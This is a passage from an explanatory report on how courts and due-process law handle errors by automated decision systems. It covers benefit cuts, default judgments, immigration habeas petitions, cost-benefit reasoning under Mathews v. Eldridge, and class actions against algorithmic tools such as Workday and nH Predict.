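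The claimants were hospitals with lawyers and the support of a national association, and it took them eight years to enforce a 90-day deadline. Most people who lose a benefit have nobody to bring such a case.

### Cases in which only one side appears

State courts receive about 98 per cent of civil cases in the United States, and debt collection, eviction, foreclosure and child support now make up most of the work in many of them. In these cases, the plaintiff is usually a company or government agency that has a lawyer, and the defendant usually does not have one. In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92 per cent of landlords had lawyers, compared with 13 per cent of tenants.

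*The New Due Process*, by Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, reports that about nine in ten people sued by a creditor never answer the claim. It also reports that about 70 per cent of debt cases and 20 to 30 per cent of evictions end in a default judgment, which a court gives to the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. Some of these defendants owe the money and sensibly decide not to spend a day in court, but others never received the papers.

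Since 2015, staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court have checked proposed default judgments in some types of debt case before the court enters them. A case-by-case study of the judgments that passed this check found that more than 10 per cent had a legal defect that should have blocked the judgment or substantially reduced the sum. A further 30 per cent had problems serious enough to require a new filing or an amendment. Marcus and colleagues, who cite these figures in arguing for rethinking due process, infer that courts without such a check must do worse. That seems likely, though nobody has made the comparison.

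These courts enter an enormous number of judgments, mostly on the plaintiff's word, and few people contest them. A court can therefore keep up with its docket and still be wrong in a tenth of its default judgments or more. Someone facing an automated decision is in similar danger. If she doesn't respond, the deployer's record is the only evidence, and a tribunal that works quickly through such cases will mostly confirm what the software decided.

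### Eighty-three thousand detention cases

Federal courts have also recently been tested by a large number of habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to make the government justify holding someone. Until 2025, immigration judges could release many detained immigrants on bond while their cases continued. The Trump administration then adopted a new reading of the law, under which people who had entered the country without permission had no right to bond, however long they had lived there. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, endorsed this reading in September 2025. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that this closed the usual route to release for potentially millions of people, and that their lawyers turned to the federal courts.

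The judiciary counted 2,305 habeas petitions from detained immigrants in the year to September 2025, a rise of 434 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigrant Bids for Detention Release Jumped Over 400% Last Year* (2026). *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) shows that filings then rose sharply to a peak in February 2026, and counts 83,328 from January 2025 to 29 September 2026. The federal district courts receive about 284,000 civil cases of all kinds in a normal year.

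Some districts had almost no experience with these petitions. The federal court in Sacramento received one in 2022 and nearly 3,900 in the first five months of 2026. The petitions have delayed other cases. In Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026), Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge in Minnesota, said that civil rights, business and contract cases had "suffered the brunt" of the delays. Marcia Morales Howard, the chief judge for part of Florida, warned that one office of her court might eventually be unable to hear any civil cases. Courts trained staff attorneys to work only on these petitions, borrowed judges from elsewhere and hired more clerks.

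Many courts coped surprisingly well. Astudillo (2026), in *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained*, analysed more than 70,000 petitions from detained immigrants for the news organisation ProPublica. Minnesota's court often ruled in under two weeks, and the busy courts in California and Florida usually took a matter of weeks. Most judges ruled against the government, and the detainees who won were released. In Mississippi, half of the resolved cases took 92 days or more. Volume does not explain the difference, since Mississippi had 871 petitions by late September and the Sacramento court's district had 7,684. The slow courts seem to have organised the work badly or given it less priority, while people stayed locked up. Some asked to be deported rather than wait, and the government deported others before a judge had ruled.

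This matters for automated decisions because a single legal interpretation caused nearly all of it. Judges still had to rule case by case, though people who trust the courts expect one ruling to settle every case. Clay Land, a federal judge in Georgia, had made what he called "clear and definitive rulings" against the policy, but he still had to order a bond hearing separately for each detainee, Newsday reported. Schiltz wrote that the government had failed to comply with scores of orders. By June 2026 the federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether the policy was lawful, so the government was not simply defying settled law. Until the Supreme Court decides the question, each detainee needs a petition, and a ruling for one helps the next mainly because the judge can write the next ruling faster.

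### Whether more money would be enough

One explanation for slow tribunals is that legislatures underfund them, and that they would keep pace if they had money for more judges. There is some evidence for this. The queue for Medicare hearings disappeared once Congress funded them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decided 41,910 cases in 2013 and 103,245 in the 2023 financial year. In 2025 it reached 92,000 by late July, earlier than ever before, and Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025) reported that it was heading for a record year. The share of appealed decisions that the court sends back was already very high, but it did not rise noticeably as output more than doubled, which is some evidence against the view that faster judging wrecks accuracy.

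The Board's backlog still barely shrank in the 2023 financial year, from 209,535 pending appeals to 208,155. A law extending benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances had brought in many new claims, and the Board's decisions also create more work. In 2025, 39 per cent of its decisions under the new process sent at least part of the case back to the benefits office, where it joined a different queue. Cases that the court sent back to the Board made up almost 14 per cent of its workload in 2022.

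Cost is another difficulty. Congress gave the Board $287 million for 2025, according to OpenOMB's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, which publishes federal budget records. The Board makes around 100,000 decisions a year, so each one costs a little under $3,000. Veterans' files are long and medical, and a simpler dispute would cost less. But at this price, hearing all 40,000 wronged people in the invented benefits system would cost about $115 million a year, not counting appeals from people whose decisions were correct. Reading a random sample of 2,000 files with the same care would cost less than $6 million.

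The agency could use the sample to estimate how many people it had wronged and, if reviewers recorded their reasons, to identify which rule was responsible. The sample would not by itself repay anybody, but the agency needs this information to begin own-motion correction. The Board's history suggests that someone other than the agency should decide what counts as an error.

Funding also arrives late, and in the meantime software can multiply decisions at almost no cost. The Medicare money came four years after the hospitals sued. At 20,000 debts a week, Robodebt made as many decisions in just over five weeks as the Board makes in a year. Australia would have needed about ten tribunals of the Board's size to hear them all. The real number would be smaller because a debt is easier to check than a disability, but most of those hearings would have reviewed the same faulty calculation.

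## What procedure does due-process balancing require for an automated decision?

The US Constitution bars government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts treat a benefit as property once the law entitles someone to it, so an agency that cuts a benefit must give the recipient some procedure. To decide how much procedure is required, judges use due-process balancing, which compares the cost of a safeguard with the errors it would prevent. Due process binds public bodies, so it rarely helps people turned down by a private employer or insurer.

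### Goldberg and Mathews

The modern law starts with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York families who lost their welfare payments and could get a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited. The family must receive notice of the reasons and have the chance to speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then base the decision on the evidence at the hearing and explain the result.

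This procedure is more or less a small trial, and Marcus and colleagues argue that the Court chose it largely for historical reasons. Conservatives had wanted trial-like hearings to restrain New Deal agencies, and liberals later wanted them for people accused of communist sympathies. By 1970 both camps saw a contest between two parties as the mark of a fair legal system. Other models were available for agencies with huge caseloads. Henry Friendly, a federal judge, suggested in 1975 that the official should investigate each case instead of waiting for the parties to present it, and Mashaw had already proposed that agencies manage their own error rates.

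The Court was more cautious in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits for several years when the Social Security Administration stopped them, based on a questionnaire and medical reports. The Court rejected his argument that he should have had a hearing first. It told judges in future cases to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure, how far "additional or substitute" safeguards would probably reduce that risk, and what more procedure would cost the government in money and staff time. The majority thought a prior hearing would add little, since disability benefits do not depend on poverty and the decision rests mainly on medical reports.

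Two passages in the opinion matter for software. In the first, the Court wrote that the risk of error depends on "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a judge has to consider the whole system even when one person sues. In the second, the Court considered reversal rates, which the parties put between 3.3 and 58.6 per cent depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. Neither figure is an error rate, for the same reasons that the insurers' 80.7 per cent is not, and the Court concluded that bare figures seldom show whether a procedure is fair.

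Lawyers often restate the test as an inequality. More procedure is due when

fall in the chance of error × loss from each error > cost of the procedure per case.

Judges almost never put numbers into the due-process balancing test. Marcus and colleagues call the balance notoriously indeterminate, because nobody can say how many dollars of staff time equal a family's home. But using numbers shows how the test works when one piece of software makes every decision.

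### A worked example

Suppose an agency's software cuts 100,000 payments in a year and gets 8 per cent of them wrong, costing 8,000 people $1,500 each. A hearing costs $400 and catches half of the wrong cuts. In the average case, the hearing therefore prevents a loss of

0.08 × 0.5 × $1,500 = $60,

which is far below its cost. Over the year, hearings for everyone would cost $40 million and avert $6 million.

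| Safeguard | Cost | Wrong cuts prevented | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hearing in every case | $40 million | 4,000 | $6 million |
| Hearings for 6,000 people who ask, 4,000 of them wronged | $2.4 million | 2,000 | $3 million |
| An audit of the software | $0.5 million | up to 8,000 | up to $12 million |

The middle row is closer to how agencies work, since they usually hold a hearing only if someone asks for one. Hearings on request pass the test because people who ask are more likely than others to have been wronged. With these figures, the hearings are worth their cost as long as more than 53 per cent of the people who ask have a good case. They still leave 6,000 wrong cuts in place.

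In the audit, specialists work out the correct answers for a set of files by hand, run the software on the same files, and trace each mismatch to the rule or data that caused it. The $12 million is an upper limit, because it assumes that the software causes every wrong cut and that the auditors find every fault in time. But the audit covers its cost if it prevents only 334 wrong cuts, about 4 per cent of the total, and a repair made this year also protects people next year.

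The result depends heavily on the loss per error. If the average wrongful cut cost the recipient more than $10,000, a hearing in every case would pass the balancing test. In his dissent in Mathews, Justice Brennan noted that the Eldridges lost their house and furniture after the benefits stopped, and that the whole family slept in one bed. Judges who count only the missing payments will reject some hearings they would order if they also counted evictions.

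An audit also weakens the case for hearings. If the software causes 6,000 of the 8,000 wrong cuts and lost documents or mistyped forms cause the rest, repairing the software leaves 2,000 errors among 94,000 cuts. The value of a hearing in the average case then falls from $60 to about $16. A hearing could help the people with lost documents, but the better the software gets, the harder it is for them to justify one by this calculation.

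The agency has no financial reason to commission the audit, because it keeps the $12 million it wrongly withheld and would pay for the audit out of its own budget. So the practical question is whether a court can order one.

### Can a court order a check of the software?

The wording of *Mathews* seems to allow safeguards other than trial procedures. The Court spoke of "substitute" safeguards, and Marcus and colleagues point out that nothing in the test limits a judge to the parts of a trial. Their main authority is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a South Carolina father spent twelve months in jail for unpaid child support. He'd had a hearing, but nobody had told him that the case depended on whether he could afford to pay. The Supreme Court denied him a right to a free lawyer but still found the procedure unconstitutional, because the state had offered no substitute, such as notice that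 ability to pay was the issue, a form asking about his finances, and an express finding on whether he could pay.

Such a form is a safeguard that a court system has to design and maintain for everyone, so it is a modest precedent for an audit. But Marcus and colleagues concede that no court has used Turner to impose a specific duty beyond what the Supreme Court prescribed for child support cases.

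In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), however, the Supreme Court held that Denver property owners had no right to be heard when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in the city by 40 per cent, because a rule that affects so many people is a matter for politics. An agency can argue that its formula is the same sort of general rule. But nobody voted for a programming mistake or announced it in public, so the people affected had no political chance to object.

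The Court in Mathews also told judges to give substantial weight to the good-faith view of the officials who run a programme. A claimant asking for an audit would have to use records that the agency holds to show how often the software errs and how many errors an audit would find. American cases about algorithms show what judges have been willing to order.

### Four American rulings

The boldest ruling came from Idaho, where about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities received a yearly Medicaid budget for their care. Many budgets fell from 2011, when the state adopted a new formula that it at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action, the federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that notices which failed to explain why a budget had dropped were probably unlawful. In 2016 the trial judge, Lynn Winmill, went further and held that the formula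 was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The evidence showed that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula because they contained errors. He ordered the state to overhaul the formula and test it regularly. The parties settled soon afterwards, and the state agreed to build a replacement.

At least one federal judge has ordered the kind of check that the worked example supports. Other judges need not follow the decision because it came from a trial court, and the plaintiffs needed the raw data and their own statistician to win.

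In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to an assessment. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, and the trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018. The courts relied on state rulemaking law, which required the department to announce new rules and invite comments. The department's announcement had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment.

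Because the plaintiffs brought a rulemaking claim, they didn't have to prove an error rate, and the order protected everyone in the programme. But the judges never decided whether the algorithm was accurate, and an agency that loses such a case can generally adopt the same tool again after announcing it properly. The Arkansas department tried to bring its algorithm back almost immediately through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked.

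*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), often cited by people who trust the courts, is narrower than its best-known line suggests. The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that secret scores denied them a fair procedure, but rejected their other constitutional claims. The parties then settled without a trial, and the district agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify.

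The Houston evidence also shows why an individual hearing can be useless against this kind of software. The program scored each teacher in relation to the others, so correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's score, and the district would not rerun the analysis to fix a single mistake. To check her own score, a teacher needed the data behind everyone's scores.

The largest case is from Tennessee, whose Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.5 million people. In March 2019 the state launched TEDS, a computerised eligibility system operated by the consulting firm Deloitte. Thirty-five children and adults who had lost their coverage filed a class action in 2020. After a trial, the U.S. District Court (2024) in Nashville found that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution and disability law. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer*, written by lawyers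 for the class, traces the violations to flaws in the system, the notices it produced and the obstacles people met when they asked for a hearing. Judge Waverly Crenshaw wrote that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before repairing system-wide errors that had ended disabled people's coverage, according to a news report republished in the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*.

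The judge wrote in his 116-page opinion that getting care should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering", but he did not order the state to repair anything. The class had asked him to reinstate hundreds of thousands of people and to appoint an expert to oversee a repair plan, and the state had objected that none of those people had given evidence. Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the class, reported that the judge sent the parties to mediation over what he should order. In September 2024, the judge confirmed that his ruling was not yet final and that the time for an appeal had not begun (Crenshaw, 2024). The class had proved its case but still had no remedy four and a half years after it sued.

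Judges in all four cases were willing to find that an agency had failed to inform people. They were slower to address the software, and only the Idaho judge ordered continued testing. Federal judges also allowed due-process claims to proceed over MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, but there too the litigation came long after the harm.

### Rival accounts of due process

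Several scholars think the meaning of due process should change. Danielle Citron, a law professor, made the first full proposal in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Her main example was Colorado, where programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. She argued that programmers who translate a statute into code end up changing policy without the public notice that a new rule requires.

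Citron wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the rules it applied to each person, and hearing officers to explain how much they had relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to test their software and let the public comment on it. She argued that a judge who balances the interests in a single case undervalues an expert's examination of the program (see also the audit row in the table). Paying for the examination looks extravagant in a dispute over one person's food stamps, but it also benefits everyone whose case the program decides later.

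Her audit trail suits a system like Colorado's, where a reader can compare a coded rule with the statute and see that they differ. It is less useful for a statistical model. In Idaho, a complete record would have shown the formula working as its designers intended, because the fault was in the data they had used to build it. A log of a machine-learning model may show only the inputs and a score. Her proposals for testing and public comment have held up better because they do not have this weakness.

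In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago argues against a general right to have a person decide one's case, since human deciders are often biased and inconsistent. The two Miami immigration judges who disagreed so widely about Colombian asylum seekers illustrate this. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, under which the state would owe people a system designed with proper regard for accuracy, privacy and equality. This would place the legal duty on the system's design, where the worked example suggests it would do the most good.

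In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its predictions come true as often as it predicts. If it gives 1,000 people an 8 per cent chance of something, it should happen to about 80 of them. Calibration alone gives people little protection. If the agency in the example marked every cut "92 per cent likely to be right", its labels would be perfectly calibrated, but 8,000 people would still lose $1,500 each. Huq asks for more than calibration, but the right he proposes has a similar difficulty in court. A woman who has lost her benefit cannot tell from her own case whether the system is well designed, and a well-designed system may still be wrong about her. Mashaw made a related criticism of Mathews in a 1976 article, arguing that a test based only on accuracy leaves out the value to people of taking part in decisions about their own lives.

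Marcus and colleagues try to keep that value with what they call mediated adversarialism. Everyone would still be entitled to a hearing before a neutral judge. The proposal adds the two ideas from the 1970s. Judges would ask the questions that a person without a lawyer doesn't know to raise, and the court system would measure its errors and correct their causes. Marcus and colleagues think the existing test already supports this when a check adds little burden. Their example is the Los Angeles court's review of default judgments, which now takes thousands of hours of staff time a year. They argue that if software can do most of that work accurately, the test would make the review a constitutional duty, at least in states that already require creditors to file proof.

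The theory was written for courts but may fit benefits agencies better. Mashaw distinguished the two in 1974. A court exists to settle a dispute, so if a debtor forgets a good defence and loses, the court has arguably done its job. A benefits agency has to carry out a statute, so if it refuses someone who qualifies, it has made a mistake, however badly she argued her case. The claim that a decision-maker owes the public a low error rate is therefore easier to defend for an agency than for a court.

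The paper acknowledges weak points in its theory, one of which would be serious for automated systems. If any check that proves cheap and effective can become a constitutional requirement, an organisation that tries one creates evidence against itself. An agency's lawyers might well advise it not to audit its software. The paper also predicts that judges would react by setting the constitutional minimum very low. A statute requiring audits would avoid both problems, but a legislature would have to be willing to pass it.

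### English courts and unfair systems

English judges do not use the Mathews test, and judicial review does not require them to compare the cost of a safeguard with the errors it would prevent. An English court can therefore strike down a faulty rule without hearing how much a repair would cost. It also has no obvious way to order an audit on the ground that the audit would be worth its cost.

Some English lawyers see promise in systemic review, where the court examines how a whole scheme works. *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) collects the arguments for applying it to software. A ruling on one person's case does not change the design and data choices that caused the error, while a court reviewing the whole system can examine its inputs and outputs.

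The UK Supreme Court narrowed that route in *A*, a 2021 case about guidance on when the police may disclose a person's record of child sex offences. Sales, one of the judges, defended the decision in his 2025 speech. He said a policy is unlawful if a court can see at the outset that a "material and identifiable number" of cases will go wrong under it. He argued that showing an unacceptable risk of unfairness isn't enough, because the law provides no measure of what is unacceptable and judges are badly placed to conduct a statistical exercise. American judges applying Mathews have to attempt roughly that exercise, even if they do it without numbers.

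If a hypothetical agency's software counts two wages in one month whenever payday falls on a weekend, a claimant should win, because anyone can read the rule and identify the people it will wrong. If the software is instead a statistical model that gets 8 per cent of cases wrong in no obvious pattern, she can prove that error rate and may still lose, because she can't identify in advance which cases the model will get wrong.

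The payday rule resembles a real one. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of four working mothers on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The automated calculation treated them as having earned double in some months and nothing in others, because their employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend or holiday. The court held that the government had acted irrationally by failing to provide for this, and the government changed the rules for everyone in that position.

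English law has something like a duty to check software, though it comes from equality legislation. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never tried to verify that the software was free of racial or sexual bias. Sales thinks the general law could impose a similar duty. Public authorities must already take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding, and he suggests this could include reasonably examining the risk of bias in a system they choose to use. He would also like the duty of candour to apply before a claim begins, so that claimants could learn how the software works in time to make an arguable case.

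He thinks there are limits judges should not cross, and raises the possibility of sending suspect systems to an expert commission able to examine the code. Gontarz reaches a similar view about Poland, where from 2014 software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. People in the least favoured profile got no attractive help, and officials kept the questionnaire secret for fear that people would learn the best answers. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the rules on collecting the data because they should have been in an act of parliament. Like the Arkansas case, this one was decided on how the government had made its rules. Gontarz concludes that Polish administrative courts have no power to review the policy choices behind such a system, and should instead review the decisions of a specialist supervisor.

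The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) announced a project on automated decisions and said that judicial review is poorly suited to them. The commission argues that public law developed to hold human officials to account and that basic questions remain open, including whether an authority may lawfully use software to carry out a given statutory duty. It called the need for a coherent framework probably the most significant current challenge in public law. It plans first to identify the main systems in government and the legal obstacles they face, and might then recommend a general statute, separate reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice.

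The Law Commission first consulted on the idea in 2021, then paused the whole programme for more than a year. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) still names the project as one of ten new ones, but leaves it off the list of the public-law team's current work. A related project, on how public bodies review their own decisions, is on that list as "paused" until the commission has the resources to begin.

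## When can thousands of claims against one system be decided together?

The Idaho and Tennessee rulings covered whole Medicaid programmes because the plaintiffs sued as a class. A class action also resolves the claims of people who never hired a lawyer, so among ordinary lawsuits it comes closest to reaching everyone harmed by a faulty system. Whether a court allows one depends mostly on how alike the claims are.

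### How a class action works

The people who bring a class action, called the named plaintiffs, sue on behalf of a group they define, such as all tenants whom a screening program has rejected since 2020. After the two sides exchange evidence, the plaintiffs ask the judge to certify the group as a class, and the defendant usually objects. If the judge refuses, the named plaintiffs can continue alone, but everyone else gets nothing from the case. If the judge agrees, the result binds every member of the class, win or lose. Most certified cases then settle, on terms the judge must approve.

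Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for class actions in US federal courts. The class must have too many members to join the suit one by one, and they must share at least one question of law or fact, a requirement known as commonality. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be fit to represent it.

The case must also fit one of the rule's categories. Plaintiffs who want an order changing how a defendant treats a whole group use Rule 23(b)(2), and members generally cannot leave the class. Plaintiffs who want money normally use Rule 23(b)(3). They must notify members, who may opt out, and show that common questions "predominate" over individual ones.

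A question is common if one answer settles it for every class member. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (Salib, 2022) gives the example of asbestos. Proving that a company's asbestos caused one man's cancer does little to show what caused anyone else's, so a court would need a separate small trial for each member. Individual questions then predominate over common ones, and the judge refuses to certify the class.

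That refusal usually ends small claims. Suppose a billing program overcharges 10,000 people by $300 each, and lawyers and experts would cost $600,000. No one would spend that much to recover $300, but the cost is $60 each if the class shares it. Software makes this worse because plaintiffs may have to pay specialists to examine a model whose owner resists disclosure, and even a $100,000 claim is not worth bringing if it would cost $200,000 to prove.

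Members of a winning class don't always collect. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 consumer settlements that required people to file a claim, and found a median claims rate of 9 per cent. A deployer that has everyone's address and bank details could pay them without a claim form, which would compensate far more of them than a larger settlement would.

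### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

Betty Dukes and other women who worked at Walmart sued the company for sex discrimination in pay and promotion, on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees in some 3,400 stores. Walmart left most such decisions to local managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the women's claims raised no common question. The majority required an issue whose answer would resolve part of every claim "in one stroke", and thought that thousands of managers using their own judgment had no shared reason for their decisions. All nine justices agreed that the claims for back pay did not belong in a Rule 23(b)(2) class.

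Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the women shared the question of whether Walmart's policy of leaving pay and promotion to managers led to discrimination. Salib agrees and argues that the majority confused having a common question with being able to win on it. Lower courts have to follow the majority, so plaintiffs now need substantial evidence of a common cause before trial.

### Why software can make claims more alike, or less

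Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2026 that AI has opposing effects on class actions. He reasons that if Walmart had run every promotion through one algorithm, the women in *Dukes* could have tested it for bias, and the result would have mattered to all of them. Software that replaces many decision-makers therefore supplies the common cause that the Supreme Court could not find in that case.

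Tenants and medical providers have sued on this basis. Tenants accuse landlords of using RealPage's rent-setting software to fix prices. Medical providers make a similar accusation about MultiPlan, whose pricing tool covers an estimated 100,000 health plans. The landlords reply that RealPage's software only recommends a rent and that each of them decides whether to accept it. If the judge believes them, the court again has many separate decisions to examine. Any organization that keeps an official involved in its automated decisions can make the same argument.

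Software can also make claims harder to decide together when it replaces a uniform policy with individual treatment. A printed leaflet gives every customer the same information, but a chatbot words its answer differently each time, and many language models can give different answers to an identical question. Wilf-Townsend cautions against overstating this, since human sales staff also say different things to different people. The difficulty is new only where the conduct used to be uniform and the difference matters to the legal claim.

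In a hypothetical case, a lender's software subtracts 50 points from the score of anyone who has moved house in the past year and refuses everyone below 600. It processes 40,000 applicants this way, in a state that forbids lenders from counting house moves. One ruling settles whether the deduction is lawful for all of them. Who lost a loan because of it depends on each applicant's score, but the lender can work this out from its own records by adding 50 points back for each refused applicant who had moved and seeing who reaches 600.

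The lender's chatbot has also answered 40,000 customers who asked about repaying a loan early. It told some that this was free, told others that there was a fee and gave the rest a vague reply. To decide their claims, a court would need to know what the chatbot told each customer, whether the customer relied on it and what they lost. Reading the transcripts alone would take 10,000 hours at 15 minutes each.

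Lawmakers can change how hard that second case is. One of the two ways Wilf-Townsend describes is to place liability "upstream", on an earlier actor such as the developer. If customers can sue the developer for selling a chatbot that it never tested on questions about fees, the failure to test is the same fact in every claim. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so no class could sue under it.

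Lawmakers can also relax the requirement to prove causation by making it unlawful merely to use a particular tool. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant claimed that a pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not use. On that theory, every applicant who took the interview had a claim, whatever their score. Such a law would let all 40,000 of the lender's chatbot customers sue without anyone reading the transcripts, but it would also compensate people whom the chatbot told the truth. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that this kind of liability can grow out of proportion to the harm.

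The federal courts have limited this second method. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, ran software that compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. A class of 8,185 people sued. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm. The other 6,332 could not recover damages in federal court, even though the same faulty matching had put alerts on their files.

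### Workday, nH Predict and SafeRent

Three lawsuits test these ideas, and a fourth, against the insurer Cigna, is following a similar timetable.

| Case | Filed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* (job screening) | February 2023 | Hearing on class certification set for March 2027 |
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* (nursing care) | November 2023 | No certification ruling; written arguments due to run to May 2027 or later |
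| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (medical claims) | 2023 | No certification ruling; written arguments due to run to February 2027 |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* (tenant screening) | May 2022 | Settled, with final approval in November 2024 |

Workday sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. He took the upstream approach, suing Workday instead of the employers. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that the company could be liable as the employers' agent.

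Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the next important ruling, from June 2026. Lin allowed a claim that the software rejects people because of signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it improperly. She also held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state, since Workday allegedly broke that law from its California headquarters. That holding could help certification, because a nationwide class is easier to manage under one state's law than under fifty.

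The plaintiffs are using two procedures. Older applicants have formed a collective action, a group lawsuit under federal age-discrimination law that covers only people who sign up. Lin gave it preliminary approval in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs have also asked her to certify classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Those classes would include everyone who fits the class definition and does not opt out.

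On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, that its customers switch on and configure the three disputed features for themselves, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people who signed up.

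This is the argument from *Dukes* with employers in place of store managers. Suing the developer does not remove individual questions if every customer uses the product differently. Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the software changed applicants' chances. The plaintiffs' difficulty is that their expert could not study age, because the data Workday handed over did not record it.

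The nH Predict case began with Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*). nH Predict bases its forecasts on a database of about six million patients. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed when the insurer cut off their care.

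The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. This helps the plaintiffs sue as a group, because if a program made those decisions instead, the breach is the same for everyone and no one has to show that a particular patient needed a longer nursing home stay.

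The same feature limits what the case can achieve. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, for the whole proposed class and not just the named patients, about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians. But UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, data and rules, because she did not think them relevant to the claim that it broke a promise about who decides. The class could therefore win without proving how often the program is wrong, and the insurer might comply by rewriting the promise.

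UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also told the court that thousands of employees took part in the decisions to end patients' care, which could support a *Dukes* defence. The best reply may be a document that Potter describes. In 2023 naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the program, set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Such a target ties thousands of separate decisions to one policy. The court order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the program in 2019.

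Lawyers for the class have also proposed a loss that all members share. Their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) says that every member paid too much for insurance, because the plan was worth less without the promised review by doctors. A damages expert could calculate the overpayment from premiums, without opening anyone's medical file. UnitedHealth answered with the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth raised this defence more than a year after the deadline for new defences. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Elkins allowed it at a hearing in September 2026 and told the parties to propose further changes to the timetable.

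The case was already behind schedule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025) set a mid-January 2027 deadline for the last written arguments connected with certification. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved that deadline to May 2027 and set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial, four years after it began. William Hull, one of the named plaintiffs, died in February 2026, and his lawyers filed a *Plaintiffs' Motion to Substitute Parties* (2026) so that his executors could take his place.

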